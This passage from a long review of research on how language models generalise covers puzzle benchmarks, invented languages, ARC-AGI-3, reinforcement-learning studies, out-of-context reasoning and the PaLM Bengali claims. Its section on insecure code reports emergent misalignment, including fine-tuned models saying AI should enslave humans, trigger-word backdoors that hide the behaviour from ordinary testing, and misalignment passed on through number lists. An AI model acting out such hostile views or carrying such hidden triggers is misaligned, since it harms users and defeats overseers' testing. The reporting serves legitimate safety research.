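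The objection about length is weaker for the Tower of Hanoi. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 10 disks would take about 10,000 tokens, far below the 64,000-token limit that Apple's team set for most models. The list would exceed the limit only at 13 disks, but models began failing at about eight. In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain repeated the tests and asked for a few moves at a time. Models still struggled at around eight disks. But when the team used only solvable river crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

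Performance can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability, because small error rates compound over many moves, as they do in long sums. A model with 99% accuracy per move solves the puzzle 73% of the time with 5 disks, 28% of the time with 7 and almost never with 10. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a model to solve a 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They told the model the strategy, used separate calls for each move, and had several calls vote on it.

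This supports the Apple finding that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure in one attempt. The drop in how much working the models wrote is also real, though it may partly be due to models cutting short a tedious list. The broader conclusion that their reasoning is an illusion does not follow, because a person working without notes would also lose track of a thousand moves.

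### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to separate rule-following from the use of familiar patterns. They described made-up languages to GPT-4o, OLMo 2, the base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3, which they tested with and without written thinking. The prompts gave the rules but no examples of the output. Each model produced 50 answers per language.

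In the first group of tests, the language consisted of pairs of letters that rarely occur in English. To check whether models would use such pairs merely because the prompt contained them, the team compared three requests: an ordinary English story, an ordinary story with the rare pairs listed in the prompt, and a story in the invented language. The table gives the median percentage of letter pairs that came from the list.

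| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, pairs listed in prompt | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3, with thinking | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |

The same list of letters had very different effects depending on the instructions for using it. Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, hardly used the rare pairs in any of the three cases.

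In the second group, models had to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending -qw. At first they often chose a verb close in meaning to the main one. When the instructions said that the extra verb should feel random, the models chose less similar verbs, but most marked fewer of them correctly.

The third group required translation between two invented systems. In one, -qw marked the past tense, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the other, -jx marked the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. A past-tense verb ending in -qw therefore had to end in -jx after translation, and copying the ending would have made it future tense. The task combined about 15 such rules. A harder version had about 17. Its answers were mainly numbers and punctuation marks and shared no characters with the prompt.

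On the harder version, Qwen3 with thinking had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen3 without thinking did no better than GPT-4o, so nearly all of Qwen3's success depended on writing out its reasoning. Qwen3 sometimes produced exactly the right translation.

To check for contamination, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found one, in unrelated contexts. They also used the Infini-gram index to see whether word-sequence counts would predict the right answers. The counts produced a correct symbol for only one of 12 prompts, and that symbol was in the wrong place. These checks cover public collections, not the private data used to train GPT-4o and Qwen.

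The team claims to have refuted the "strong" stochastic parrot view, which it defines as the claim that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can ultimately explain what models do. The exact translations are good evidence against that claim, since a table of word sequences could not produce them. Some of the other evidence is weaker. On the easier translation task, for example, all the models' answers scored better than random strings, but so would an answer that copied suitable word endings without understanding the tenses. The results also do not settle the original argument about meaning, and the team says it has not shown understanding equivalent to a person's.

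Familiar patterns still influenced the output. Every model used more rare letter pairs in English stories after merely seeing the list, though Llama's increase was slight. Writing a whole story in unfamiliar letter pairs also seemed harder for most models than the double-verb tasks, which had more rules but let them write mostly in English. The researchers treat this ranking as exploratory because they scored the tasks differently. The ranking fits McCoy's finding that even a model able to follow a procedure can do worse when the right answer is unlikely text.

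### Pulleys, stoves and people

A model that relies on a rule of thumb can also appear to understand how something works. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave four models from 2023 and 2024 code that draws pulley systems and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. The right answer was always a whole number from 1 to 5. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 26.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among those five numbers.

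Its estimates still rose with the true values, because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater advantage. All four models seem to have relied largely on counting pulleys, though they ignored most irrelevant details such as ceiling height. When Robertson and Wolff paired each working system with a random jumble of the same parts, the models picked the working one fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.8 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give, in a further test where the parts of the faulty system were connected but passed no force to the weight. These models are now old, and the tests also required them to read diagrams from code, so the study is weak evidence of what current models can do with pulleys.

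People also make mistakes when the details of a problem change. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. Most people (79%) chose "colder". With stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did, although the stew was also on the table.

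The models tended to score lower on the scenarios that people found difficult. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, the scores of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 had a 0.89 correlation with people's accuracy. A second group of 70 people often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so inattention doesn't explain most of the mistakes. People were right 71% of the time on average, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. These two models matched the pattern of human errors less closely because they avoided many of those errors.

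Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off attention heads in the smaller models. Removing the heads that responded to details, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, reduced the match with people much more than removing those that responded to relations such as "north of". They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. In the stew problem, readers may instead assume that a story mentions a stove for a reason, and so picture the pot on it, which would be a mistake about what the text means rather than about heat.

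In other tests, people have handled changed rules much better than models have. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" but with the alphabet shuffled. People still did well, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models' main difficulty was counting positions in the new alphabet, and that GPT-4 solved the puzzles about as well as people when it could run code. So failing an altered problem doesn't prove that a system can't reason, and comparisons with people depend on which tools each may use.

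### Games without instructions

The ARC tests, which the engineer François Chollet began in 2019, are meant to make every problem unfamiliar. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5% of these puzzles. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. Its training had included 75% of the public practice puzzles. By 2026, the best models were scoring about 98%.

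The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games. The system gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score also takes into account how many actions it uses compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that people can solve all of the games, meaning that each game has been within human reach and not that every player solves every one. Progress on the hidden games in 2026 was very fast:

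| Date | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9 |

A harness is the program that connects a model to the game. It describes the current screen, sends the model's actions to the game and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see. In a long game, a model may lose track of what it has already tried, and a good harness can preserve that information in a shorter form. The Foundation's Standard harness is the same for every company, so it gives the fairer comparison. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the record of play. Both September scores are for the same model on the same day, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness.

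Training on similar games may also have contributed to the rise. The Foundation publishes some example games, and developers can write many more in the same style. Practising on these would not reveal the rules of the hidden games, but it could teach a model useful habits, such as trying each control once and watching what changes. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from such practice and how much from broader improvements. Either way, Astra had to work out rules that nobody had told it, which it could not have done with stored answers alone. But if a company trains a model for a test, it is aiming at the ability the test measures, so a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't necessarily show an ability that the model wasn't trained to have.

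## Training experiments in which narrow training had wide effects

Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer meant to produce a particular ability, but researchers who do the training know exactly what they added. They can train a model on something narrow, test it on something else, and compare it with a copy that had different additional training or none. They still don't know everything in the pretraining text, which matters in several of these experiments.

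### Office tasks and software repairs

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks. One task might be to recommend which software subscriptions a company should cancel, after finding the contracts, costs and usage figures in different files. They first trained the model on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, where the reward was the share of a task's requirements that it met. None of the tasks involved software engineering. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt.

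| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 office tasks kept out of training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon, work with many different tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| BFCL-V4, calling software functions correctly | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, repairs to real software | 20.5 | 26.3 |

The trained model also approached the repairs differently. It ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added 112 lines of code on average instead of 416. In one repair that removed old functions, only the trained model searched the rest of the program for code that still used them. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that long office tasks taught the model to keep track of its goals and check its results, habits that also help with programming.

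The researchers call this explanation a hypothesis. They trained one model once, and did not compare long tasks with short ones or office tasks with software tasks. They also compared only the starting model with the finished one, so the gain could come from copying Kimi, whose own training presumably included a lot of programming. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data and benefits if such data prove valuable.

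The gain is probably not due to chance in the choice of test questions. Both models attempted the same 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and the trained model solved 77 that the original had failed. Since the net gain was about 42, the trained model must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A split of 77 to 35 would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good, though a second training run could give a different result. The counts may not be exact, because the paper lists 12 newly solved office tasks, but a score of 27.5% on 40 tasks means only 11 were solved in total.

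*Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) reports that training models on symbolic exercises with no real-world content improved their performance on realistic tasks. The exercises covered deduction, induction and abduction (reasoning from an effect to a likely cause), and the deduction exercises gave the most reliable benefit. The study used only one type of exercise for each kind of reasoning.

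### Rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) described a model called R1-Zero. The company started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned or for how long.

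For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. If their rewards are r₁, …, r₁₆, the training program gives answer i a value of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

and adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

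R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In one answer the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait" and started again. It also began to mix English and Chinese within a piece of reasoning, which nobody had rewarded either.

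The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared now and then between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. At step 8,200, however, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and the report attributes a jump in both score and answer length to that change. The same change may also have caused the sudden rise of "wait".

DeepSeek-V3-Base may have been able to check its own work before any reinforcement learning. According to the report, its 14.8 trillion tokens of training text contained a lot of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues found self-corrections in DeepSeek-V3-Base's output. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, the same training on number puzzles, and Qwen improved far more. Before this training, Qwen already checked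 its steps and abandoned approaches that weren't working, which Llama rarely did. Llama caught up when the team first trained it on examples of this behaviour, even if the answers in the examples were wrong.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

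Suppose a base model, one that has been pretrained but not trained further, solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Reinforcement learning raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 3% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve A at least once and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%. The trained model averages only 50% because it never solves B.

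Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the team read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems it rarely got right, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

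The training formula helps explain the limit, because if all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every Aᵢ is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with this by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the solutions came from a teacher model, the gain doesn't show that reward alone produces new methods. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia did report such a case in 2025, in which much longer reinforcement learning let a small model solve problems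 that its base model failed in every attempt.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the particular token choices that account for the difference between a 4-billion-parameter base model and a copy trained by reinforcement learning. The base model wrote the answers, but wherever the two models had different top choices for the next token, the researchers used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. The table gives the share of 120 AIME problems solved in a single attempt.

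| How the answer was written | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two differ | 14.7 |
| The same, with the trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens therefore recovered about nine tenths of the gain, and a single opening word recovered a third. The borrowed tokens greatly changed what followed, as the average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) left a base model's parameters unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train only a few vectors to add to its activations. This reproduced much of the gain from ordinary training,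 and one of the vectors mainly made answers begin with words such as "To" and "Step".

Zhang and colleagues describe the dispute as unsettled. The evidence so far suggests that the model already checked its own work occasionally before it was trained into R1-Zero, and that reward made it do so regularly. The change still matters to users, because an ability that works once in a hundred attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the successful attempt.

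### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can combine facts from separate training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on statements about five places with code names. One example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. Others gave distances or compass directions to other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single example named the place or gave enough information to identify it.

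When the researchers then asked which city "City 50337" stood for, the model answered "Paris". Across ten fine-tuned models and all five cities, the answer was right 56% of the time. The models also did fairly well on questions that took another step. When they had to pick a city's local food from a list that included food from neighbouring countries, they gave the right option an average probability of 57%. As a control, the researchers swapped the code names to measure how often a model would give the answer for one city when asked about another. The models did consistently better than this baseline. But all five cities were world-famous, which probably made them easier to name.

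A simple statistical model could do the first half of this task. For known cities c₁, …, c_n at distances d₁, …, d_n, least squares would find the latitude and longitude x that minimise

Σᵢ (dᵢ − distance(x, cᵢ))²

A simple statistical model with only two parameters would place the city quite accurately, but it would not output "Paris" or anything about food, because neither is in the data. The language model connected the city's position to what it had learned in pretraining.

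Other versions of the experiment used different kinds of hidden information. After training on the inputs and outputs of a function with a random name, models could often write its definition, including unusual ones such as x + 883, but they did worse on more complicated functions. When each set of examples came from one of two unnamed functions, models did better than guessing but were usually wrong. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. GPT-3.5 couldn't work out the cities when up to 200 of the same examples were in its input and it had to answer without written reasoning, so the ability seems to have come from the fine-tuning itself.

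Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, using a common method that saves computation by training only small added matrices. In many cases, this had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's activations. They then trained only such a vector, adding it wherever the code name appeared, and the model could again answer questions about the city. They hypothesize that pretraining had already given the model a representation of the city, linked to its country, language and food. Moving the code name toward that representation would lower the loss on distances and also make the model's other knowledge of the city available.

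The explanation fits some tasks well. One model learned to pick the safer of two options, without labels marking which was safer, and could then describe itself as cautious. The vector behind this change pointed toward words for "lower" and "cautious" in several languages. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) likewise reproduced trained behaviour with a single vector. In the city and function tasks, however, the trained vector didn't resemble the difference between the activations for the code name and those for the real name. Wang and colleagues also got results on these two tasks only when they trained a single layer; ordinary fine-tuning of all the layers failed almost completely. The ability therefore depends on the model and on details of the training.

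The same tendency to connect facts can produce errors. Suppose the new training data describe several people who live in Lyon and happen to keep bees. A model may correctly infer that another resident of Lyon speaks French, but also wrongly infer that she keeps bees. *Generalization or Hallucination* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence from five language models that both kinds of inference come from one mechanism, which links things that occur together whether or not one causes the other.

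### Facts that work in one direction

Models often fail at an inference that looks much easier. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", with 30 wordings of each. When the training examples gave the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 97% of the time, but it could almost never supply the description from the name. When the examples gave the name first, the model couldn't supply the name from the description, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

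"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar gap in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it knew that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The same models can easily reverse a fact that is in their input, so they can make the inference, but training on the fact doesn't store the reversed version.

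An n-gram model has this limitation too, because counting what follows "Daphne Barrington is" doesn't help predict what follows "the director of". A linear regression has it less, since you can solve price = a + b × area for area. Next-token training lowers the loss on the second half of a sentence given the first, but does little to teach the model to predict the first half from the second.

This is consistent with the experiment with cities, in which the name "City 50337" came before the answer in both the training examples and the questions. If training attaches a vector to the code name, as Wang's team found, the information is available whenever the code name appears, but not when a question mentions only Paris. The function task did require some reversal, since models had to find an input from an output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models could do this because they had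 learned how to invert functions during pretraining. Developers can also reduce the problem by training models on text in both normal and reversed order. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta found that this greatly improved models' performance on reversed facts.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a harmful kind of transfer, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

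Control models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the requests said that it was for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore didn't produce the effect, which seems to depend on what kind of author would write such code without warning anyone. In another version, the training code was insecure only if the request contained a certain trigger word. The resulting model gave harmful answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal without it, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the problem.

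Other groups soon repeated the result with different data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists later studies that produced it with risky financial advice and examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A version of Betley's paper published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

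Most answers from the original GPT-4o experiment were still normal, and an open Qwen model trained on the same code was affected much less. Training on 500 distinct examples instead of 6,000 had a much weaker effect. In June 2025, a team at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to undo most of the effect.

The OpenAI team also found a direction in the model's activations that was active on pretraining text in the voice of morally dubious characters. Adding this direction to an ordinary model made its answers harmful, and subtracting it from a misaligned model made its answers better. This is close to Wang's explanation for the cities, but with a type of character instead of a city. Turner and Soligo's group could limit a model's bad advice to medicine by penalising changes in its other answers. The general change reached a low loss with a smaller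 adjustment to the parameters, which may be why training without the penalty produced it.

Harmless data can also have wide effects. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 bird names from a book of the 1830s, many no longer in use. More than half of the model's answers to unrelated questions then read as if they came from the nineteenth century, and one named the telegraph as a recent invention. Training on modern bird names had no such effect. In another test, they used 90 innocent statements about tastes and family history that together matched Adolf Hitler, though none would identify anyone by itself. The model combined these scattered facts, as GPT-3.5 did with the distances from Paris, and adopted Hitler's views.

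### A preference passed on through numbers

In those experiments, a person who read all the training data might have guessed the connection. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described a case in which reading the data would not have revealed it, which they called subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. After discarding any output that contained anything except numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose the owl 60% of the time, up from 12%. Training on lists from a model without the instruction made no such difference.

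The same method passed on harmful behaviour. A model made misaligned by training on insecure code produced lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, compared with under 1% for the controls.

The effect largely disappeared when the model that wrote the lists (the teacher) and the model that learned from them (the student) had different base models. For example, lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the preference to a Qwen model. This suggests that the lists carry small statistical traces of the teacher's parameters rather than a hidden message about owls, which any capable model might have learned.

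A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the student predicts w · x, where w is its list of coefficients, and the teacher has the coefficients w + Δ because of some earlier training. The student takes one small step of size η to reduce its squared error on the teacher's outputs for the inputs x₁, …, x_n. Its coefficients change by

η Σᵢ (Δ · xᵢ) xᵢ

and the component of this change in the direction of Δ is proportional to η Σᵢ (Δ · xᵢ)², which can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student moves toward the teacher or stays where it is in that direction. If Δ came from a small training step toward liking owls, moving along it should also make the student like owls more.

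Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for neural networks. They replace each xᵢ with a list of how much a slight change in each parameter would change the output. That list depends on the current parameters, so the argument fails for a student that starts from a different base. The proof covers only one small training step, but the real students took many. The teacher in the main experiment also got its preference from an instruction rather than training, so the proof explains the result only loosely.

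Later in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer depends on a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have produced different output. When they excluded these tokens from the student's loss, the preference mostly stopped transferring. Small changes, such as rewording the requests for numbers, also usually prevented the transfer. This makes accidental transfer less likely in practice, although developers often train new models on text from earlier versions that share their base.

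### What people expected

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of an unforeseen effect in these experiments. Betley and colleagues found it by accident. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to judge how surprising each of several possible results would be, without saying which were real. Turner and Soligo's group reports that experts found the actual result highly unexpected.

Other teams were looking for roughly what they found. Ritchie and colleagues set out to test whether training on long tasks would transfer to other fields. DeepSeek skipped human examples because its researchers suspected that these would limit the reasoning strategies a model tried. Even so, the *DeepSeek-R1* report describes the model's "wait" as an "aha moment" for the researchers as well. Treutlein's team designed its tasks to detect inference from scattered facts. By the time of the bird-name experiment,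 Betley's team already knew that narrow training could have wide effects and was looking for odd examples.

Someone familiar with simple models could have expected either narrow or wide effects. A trigram table has a separate entry for each context, so adding insecure code to its training text would hardly change what it predicts in a conversation about boredom. In a regression, though, every example affects the same few parameters. A line fitted to the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) predicts 10 at x = 10. If the last point changes to (2, 5), the new line is y = 2.5x − 0.5, and the prediction becomes 24.5. A statistician would expect this distant effect and could calculate it in advance. No one could have calculated that training a language model on insecure code would affect its answers about ruling the world, because no one had a list of which behaviours depend on the same parameters.

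These experiments also can't show how often narrow training has wide effects. Owain Evans, a researcher in Berkeley, co-authored the studies on scattered facts, the reversal curse, insecure code, bird names and number lists, and his group looks for surprising ways in which models generalise. Researchers are also less likely to publish a fine-tuning run that changed only what they meant to change.

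## Cases from released and tested systems

Released products and large test models provide different evidence from training experiments, because researchers often run those experiments to find surprises, while companies built most of the products and models for other reasons. For each reported surprise, it helps to ask whether the developers trained the system for the ability, whether the training data contained examples of it, and whether anyone had predicted it. Announcements of new abilities often cover only the first of these questions.

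### Opinions in a review predictor

In an early case, published by OpenAI in April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a neural network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*). The network, which was not a transformer, read one character at a time and updated a list of 4,096 numbers that summarized the text so far.

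The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to predict from those numbers whether a review was positive or negative. Almost all of the regression's accuracy came from one of the 4,096 numbers. By comparing that number with a single cut-off, they classified 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 numbers gave 92.9%, and an established method based on sequences of up to three words gave 91.9%. The number also affected the text the network generated. When the researchers held it at its positive extreme, the network produced favourable reviews, and at the negative extreme it produced mostly complaints.

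The training didn't reward the network for classifying opinions. But the data were full of opinions, and Radford and his co-authors had chosen product reviews because they wanted a network that represented sentiment well. They found the ability in a form they couldn't fully explain, though they thought that sentiment probably helps to predict the text of a review. For instance, after "broke within two days", "waste of money" is a more likely continuation than "highly recommended".

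The network's main advantage over simple methods was that it needed few labelled examples. On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled reviews. With the full set of 598,000 reviews, Radford and colleagues reached 95.2%, slightly less than the 95.6% of a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most common word sequences.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Radford was also the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its developers trained it only to predict the text of about eight million web pages. They suspected that a large enough model would learn to do some of the many tasks demonstrated in web text, so they tested GPT-2 on several.

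"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" reports that GPT-2 produced text resembling a summary when "TL;DR:" was added to the end of a news article. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read" and often introduces a summary online. The output scored only slightly better than three sentences picked from the article at random, and the score fell by 6.4 points without the abbreviation. GPT-2 had evidently learned what usually follows "TL;DR:", but not how to summarise well.

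GPT-2's developers reported that its ability to translate surprised them more, because they had removed pages that weren't in English. About 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40 gigabytes of training text, including some phrases next to their English translations. GPT-2 hadn't been trained specifically to translate, and it did so poorly. It scored 11.5 for French to English on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with one by a person. The best system of the time that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5.

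When OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020, it already had reason to expect that a larger model would learn tasks from its input, and it had built GPT-3 partly to test this. The Stanford remark that nobody had anticipated in-context learning is therefore more accurate for the years before GPT-2 than for OpenAI's researchers in 2020. The developers also checked whether the model had memorised the arithmetic problems in their tests. They searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 subtractions from the tests, and found 17 of the additions and two of the subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem, but its results make copying an unlikely explanation for most of the correct answers.

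GPT-3's ability to write code was less expected. In July 2020, the developer Sharif Shameem demonstrated a tool that used GPT-3 to turn descriptions of web pages into working code. OpenAI's researchers later wrote that GPT-3 could produce simple programs although they had not explicitly trained it for this. Its training text came largely from the Web, where code is common. The early demonstrations made GPT-3 look more capable than it was. When OpenAI tested it on 164 short programming problems in 2021, it solved none, while Codex, a smaller GPT model with further training on code, solved 28.8%.

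### Had PaLM learned Bengali by itself?

In April 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google system, which BuzzFeed News identified as PaLM, had taught itself a language. The presenter said it had "adapted on its own" to questions in Bengali, a language it wasn't trained to know. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that after very little prompting it could "translate all of Bengali" (also quoted in AIwire, 2023).

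Google's own paper on PaLM contradicts the presenter. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that the paper lists Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million of them were Bengali. Emily Bender, co-author of the "stochastic parrot" paper, objected to Manyika's claim as well, asking what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it.

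Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. It said PaLM had learned only to complete sentences in many languages, and that the ability to translate or answer questions had emerged without training. This claim is easier to defend than the one Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made in 2022, when he said that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

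A month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) checked the training data in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. Two of the three worked at Google. They used software to find passages that contained both English and another language, then searched those passages for sentences with nearly the same meaning. They found more than 30 million translated pairs across 44 languages, including about 43,000 for Bengali, so Pichai's statement was wrong.

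The pairs were also of good quality. Briakou and her co-authors trained an ordinary translation system from scratch on 3.3 million French–English pairs, and it scored 37.3 on BLEU. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection scored 38.1.

To measure how much the pairs mattered, the researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without them, replacing any text they removed with other text. The table gives the models' BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt.

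| Model | All text | Without passages containing translations | English text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 12.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 24.0 | 22.2 | 17.3 |

Passages with translations made up half a per cent of the training examples, but without them the smaller model lost more than half its translation score, while the larger model lost much less. Even when trained on almost nothing but English, the larger model could translate to some extent, perhaps because the filters missed some foreign text and because the languages use the same alphabet as English and have many similar words. It could do this only for languages written in the Latin alphabet, and Bengali has its own script.

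The experiment doesn't show how much PaLM itself relied on the Bengali pairs. The removal tests only went up to models with 8 billion parameters, which could hardly translate Bengali and similarly rare languages under any condition. The full PaLM did much better. With five examples in the prompt, it averaged 35.4 BLEU when translating about a thousand Wikipedia sentences into English from Bengali and 28 other less common languages.

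PaLM could translate Bengali, and no one has shown that Google trained it for this as a separate task. But its training data contained both Bengali and examples of translation. The ability was also not very surprising by 2023, since GPT-2 had translated from French four years earlier and Pichai had shown PaLM answering questions in Bengali on stage in 2022.

### A video generator that solves mazes

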